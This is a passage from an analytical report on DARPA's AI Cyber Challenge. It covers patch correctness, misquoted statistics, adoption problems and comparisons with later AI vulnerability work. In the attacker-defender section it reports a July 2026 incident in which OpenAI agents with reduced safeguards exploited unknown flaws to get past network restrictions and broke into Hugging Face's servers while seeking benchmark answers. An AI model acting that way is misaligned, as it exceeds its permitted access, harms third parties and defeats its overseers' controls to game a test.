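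The last row of the table comes from Kim, Min and colleagues, who examined the 42 Atlantis patches that had passed the team's own checks and judged 31 to be correct. The organisers also accepted 31, but out of an official count of 37. That count excludes duplicates, which may explain the difference of five. The winner's error rate was 16 per cent if the total is 37 and 26 per cent if it is 42.

Official scoring included a manual review, according to both of Team Atlanta's papers. But the organisers did not publish its detailed results, and Zhang and colleagues say a future competition should add an evaluation of semantic correctness. A patch that earned points had probably passed some human inspection, but it isn't clear how thorough that inspection was.

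Team Atlanta's own review also found that 27 of 28 patches for planted flaws were correct, compared with only 4 of 14 for flaws the organisers had not intended, which included real vulnerabilities and accidental side effects of planting others. The team attributes the lower rate to a lack of functional tests for the unintended flaws. In one case, a Java program crashed while reading malformed JSON, and the patch caught the error and returned nothing instead of fixing the parsing code. The sample is small, but maintainers mostly deal with flaws for which nobody has written special tests, so the lower rate may be closer to what they would see.

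One of the four correct patches fixed a real flaw in PDFBox that caused endless recursion when a document's pages referred to each other in a circle. The patch matched the fix that the PDFBox developers adopted, apart from one blank line. Someone suggested that fix to the developers after Atlantis generated its patch, but the Atlantis team can't confirm that the fix came from Atlantis.

### Tests of newer models

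The models in these systems date from 2025 or earlier. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five newer models on 63 crashes from the final. Each agent received the code, the build tools, a crashing input and the crash log. Zhang and colleagues cite the test as evidence of "striking performance" in repair. However, the competition's flaws and reference patches are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Shen and colleagues found that about one in four of the fixes they studied was a memorised patch.

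Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password reported much less encouraging results in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026. They required a patch to close every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, 26.0 per cent of the 6,080 patches met this standard, 20.1 per cent fixed the flaw but changed behaviour, and 53.9 per cent failed to fix it or introduced a new vulnerability. More than a third of the successful patches blocked the demonstration attack without addressing its cause.

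The two tests differ in ways that favour Team Atlanta's agents. About half of the AIxCC flaws had simple, local fixes, whereas 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose official patches changed several files, functions or code paths. Team Atlanta's agents always had a reproducible crash to work from, while 1Password varied the quality of the information and sometimes gave the models incorrect guidance. Its 26 per cent figure therefore measures performance on difficult repairs under mixed conditions and doesn't apply to patching in general.

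The 1Password result comes from thousands of patches for only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) acknowledges that performance varied widely between them. The two models also graded the patches, including their own. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, says the paper admits that its grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the percentages are unreliable, although missed defects would normally make the patches look better than they were.

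In *cve bench* (2026), a smaller test, the best of five models fixed half of 20 real vulnerabilities, a result between these extremes. Five of the security tests initially rejected valid fixes, and correcting those tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points. Automatic tests can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

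## What is the event cited to prove, and do the citations hold?

AIxCC measured how well seven programs found and repaired flaws in code that the organisers had prepared. Officials and commentators have cited it as evidence that defenders are gaining on attackers and that hospitals and other essential services are becoming safer.

### What the organisers claimed

DARPA's announcement called the competition a "pivotal inflection point for cyber defense". AIxCC produced only two measurements, the semifinal and the final, under different rules, which is too little to show that a trend changed. Kathleen Fisher, who heads DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gave a better argument in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a September podcast episode. She said the competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win but changed their minds when they saw how much AI added. Her account fits the evidence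 that language models reached flaws that plain fuzzing missed, although the competitors were not neutral witnesses.

Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said the technology would give defenders a "much-needed edge". The final's results can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers, because the final had no attackers. Each system worked alone on its own copy of the code, whereas in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge the machines attacked one another.

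The boldest claim was about hospitals. Jennifer Roberts, who directs ARPA-H's Resilient Systems Office, said on the podcast that the results could help make ransomware attacks on hospitals "a thing of the past". She was expressing a hope and didn't claim that the systems had stopped any attack. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* goes further, stating that the teams had shown they could secure the open-source software that American health care relies on. ARPA-H had committed $20 million to the prizes and putting the technology into use.

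The final offers little support for either statement. Three of its 24 projects were specifically medical: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts health records between formats. According to Zhang and colleagues' list, none of the three contained a planted flaw, so the headline rates for finding and repairing flaws don't cover medical software. The systems did find a real flaw in healthcare-data-harmonization, but repairing a library doesn't stop an attacker from logging in to a hospital network with a stolen password.

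### How the figures changed in the retelling

The first news reports contained some errors. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* stated that the teams "uncovered 70 synthetic vulnerabilities", but they had found 54, and 70 was the number DARPA then said it had planted. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) attached the 77 per cent discovery rate to the 43 flaws the teams had patched, but 43 of 70 is 61 per cent.

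Other writers presented planted flaws as real discoveries. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote that the seven teams "collectively found 54 new vulnerabilities in a target system, in four hours (of compute)". The organisers had written these flaws for the competition. Readers would naturally assume that the 54 were real discoveries, because the sentence comes between two examples of them: more than 1,000 vulnerabilities that XBOW submitted through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, and dozens that Google's Big Sleep found in open-source projects. The phrase "a target system" is also wrong, because the organisers had spread the planted flaws over 17 projects.

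The "four hours" figure may come from Cybersecurity Dive, which reported from DEF CON that DARPA gave each team "four hours of cloud compute time". But the scored round ran for about 143 hours. Four hours was the limit for each challenge in the semifinal a year earlier, so someone may have confused the two rounds.

The most consequential misquotation is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks written for governments, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its executive summary states that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". The chapter on cyberattacks correctly explains that the organisers had introduced these flaws, but still credits a single system with finding them. All seven systems together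 found 77 per cent of the 70 flaws, and Team Atlanta's winning system found at most 61 per cent.

The percentage was also out of date, since DARPA's recount had raised the combined rate to 86 per cent. Bengio and colleagues overstated one system's result and understated the combined result of all seven. They may not have known about the recount, because they used evidence published before December 2025 and DARPA's correction is undated. DARPA's podcast still gave the total as 70 in late September.

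The same chapter also says that the agent placed in the top 5 per cent of over 400 mostly human teams. AIxCC had no such ranking, because its 42 semifinal entrants were all machines. The figure matches a different event, AI vs. Humans, which Petrov and Volkov ran in March 2025 and describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). The 48-hour contest had 403 registered teams and 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. The best AI agent solved 19 puzzles and came 20th, which put it in the top 5 per cent of all teams, or the top 13 per cent of those that solved at least one puzzle. Players in this kind of contest look for a hidden string of text, which is very different from finding and repairing an unknown flaw in a large program.

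Later writers repeated the combined claim. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026) named AIxCC as the competition in which one agent both found 77 per cent of the flaws and beat most of the 400 teams. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review* gave both figures and told people responsible for application security that the result "should land heavily". The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gave only the top 5 per cent result and didn't name the competition. That statement is correct on its own, because it describes the puzzle contest.

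Some sources cited the event accurately. OODA Loop's *Attack of the Killer Script Kiddies* clearly separated the artificial flaws from the "more than a dozen" that DARPA hadn't inserted. *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, cited only the semifinal's SQLite3 bug, as an early point in a trend in what AI could find. That use is modest, and the record supports the discovery, although SQLite's own developers made the fix that reached its users.

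### What holds up

AIxCC's results are still favourable when described accurately. The systems repaired 43 planted flaws without human help and found real bugs that an outside firm could reproduce. Not all of their patches were trivial. DARPA reported that four teams produced one-line patches and that one team scored with a patch of more than 300 lines.

DARPA also reported that every team found a real vulnerability. The claim is plausible but hard to check for Lacrosse, which came last. A proof of vulnerability (PoV) earned between 1 and 2 points, so Lacrosse's 1.68 points can only have come from one PoV. Either that PoV was for a real flaw, or DARPA counted something that earned no points.

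The organisers kept their promise to release the systems. Four were public on the day of the announcement, and all seven were public by 22 September 2025. Trail of Bits also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

### From released code to a working tool

At DEF CON, Carney told developers that there was "no excuse not to leverage this flavor of automation". Half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the released systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". They examined all seven code bases and identified three obstacles:

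- **Dependence on the competition's cloud.** The systems expected an Azure environment that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.
- **Duplicated infrastructure.** Each team had built its own tools for tracking model spending, rebuilding programs and testing patches, so each would have to maintain them separately as cloud platforms and model providers changed.
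- **No separable parts.** A user could not combine one team's fuzzer with another team's patcher without rewriting one of them.

"Largely unusable" is a little harsh, because the same study lists standalone versions of three systems and a guide to running a fourth locally. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, were also presenting their own solution, a common framework called OSS-CRS. But their account of Atlantis is convincing, since they had to adapt it before it would run anywhere else.

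Adapting each of three bug-finding parts took between one and just over four person-days. Chin and colleagues ran the result on eight open-source projects, using one 32-core machine, with a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 of model use per run. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them highly severe. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet responded on the other six. The framework still needs a project that follows OSS-Fuzz conventions, as more than 1,000 do, and has at least one harness.

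DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to speed up adoption. In August 2025, Nextgov described this money as already distributed, but Carney told The Record that teams would have to show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. In practice, DARPA rewarded teams for finding and fixing flaws in important software and working with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA had awarded $830,000, or 59 per cent of the available money, by the time the programme ended in March 2026. That is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws the teams found, although the article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project. The 83 may therefore be a count of payments rather than of distinct flaws.

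Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori now sells a system called Xint, but one of its researchers, Tyler Nighswander, said the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations. Some companies didn't see how the system would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

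The most promising government project is Trail of Bits' work with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The company says this work has led to many fixes. But device software usually comes as compiled binary code, which AIxCC did not cover, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system. The project supports the hospital claim better than anything in the final, but it also shows how much work remained afterward.

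### Why a written patch is not yet a repair

In the competition, a patch earned points once it passed the organisers' checks. Outside the competition, a maintainer has to confirm that the bug matters, read the patch, decide whether it changes anything users rely on, and merge it. The project then has to publish a new version, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Many infrastructure operators struggle to test patches on their customised equipment, and they can't patch some of it at all.

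Maintainers are already short of time. Chin and colleagues cite the curl project, which closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and the developers of the video tool FFmpeg, who criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches. A cyber reasoning system can help with both problems, because a PoV lets maintainers confirm the bug and a patch gives them a starting point for the fix. But it also creates more work, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong, and checking patches by hand is slow.

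OpenAI's later work with Trail of Bits still relied on people at this stage. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer, because even the most advanced models produced many false positives. The engineers also removed duplicates, reassessed each flaw's severity and prepared patches in the form each project preferred. Maintainers decided which patches to use.

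### The same discovery can serve an attacker

A PoV helps anyone who wants to break into a program, because it identifies an input that the program can't handle safely. Turning a crash into control of a machine takes further steps, which AIxCC didn't require. But the finalists' systems and the software they searched are public, so attackers can use them too.

Attackers also risk less than defenders, because a failed attack often has few consequences for them, while a bad patch can break a service that people depend on. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which slows adoption, and that attackers face no such constraint. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) notes that a patch that stops the original exploit may fail against the next attack. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI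 agents, running with reduced safeguards, used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past network restrictions. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to a benchmark.

Defenders also have advantages. They can search new code before releasing it, as AIxCC's delta scans simulated, and they have the project's tests and build tools. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine companies finding and repairing flaws automatically before software goes into use, though they call their scenarios "speculations". Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The answer probably depends largely on how quickly users install repairs. Defenders should gain most where software updates itself within days, and attackers where known flaws stay unpatched for years. AIxCC timed systems only until they submitted a patch,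 so it has no data on how quickly users install one.

### How the event compares with work in 2026

In the final, teams competed with systems they had finished by June 2025, using the models of that time. Later models have changed both what AI can find and what developers are willing to release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This is compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's view that progress in finding flaws was on trend.

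The AIxCC finalists were not very impressed by Mythos. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and find only minor bugs. Both work for firms with competing tools, and Atlantis alone spent over $100,000 in the final, although that covered 24 projects. The $50 runs with OSS-CRS are better evidence that AIxCC systems can be inexpensive.

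OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was on a much larger scale. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published by OpenAI on 4 November 2026, describes a pipeline that finds flaws, validates them, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. One run produced patches for 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents also built a working exploit for each flaw, giving them root access, or full control of the machine. OpenAI reports that maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws.

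| | AIxCC final (2025) | Atlantis with OSS-CRS (2026) | OpenAI pipeline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 24 projects | 8 projects | Linux kernel |
| What counted as a find | A crash through a supplied harness | A previously unknown bug | A flaw that gives an attacker root access |
| Flaws found | 54 planted, 25 real | 10 real | 948 real |
| Reported cost | About $359,000 for seven systems | Up to $50 of model use per run | $1.2 million in API fees |

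OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws are 38 times the 25 real flaws found in AIxCC, but that ratio doesn't measure how much AI improved, because DARPA had dropped the kernel from the final and gave no points for a flaw that a system could not trigger through a harness. The flaws also differed in severity. Many of AIxCC's real flaws only made a program crash, while each of OpenAI's gave an attacker full control of a machine. Discovery rates can't be compared either. AIxCC's organisers had a list of the flaws they planted, so they could calculate that the systems found 54 of the 63, or 86 per cent, but nobody knows how many flaws OpenAI's pipeline missed.

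The costs are also hard to compare because the figures cover different things. OpenAI's 2026 run cost about $1,280 per flaw. That is about eight times DARPA's $152 per successful task, but about an eleventh of the $14,400 per flaw obtained by dividing the finalists' total costs by the 25 real flaws they found. DARPA's figure counts several kinds of submission as successes, while the $14,400 includes the cost of searching for planted flaws. OpenAI's figure covers only API fees, not the work of building the pipeline or the time maintainers spend reviewing its patches.
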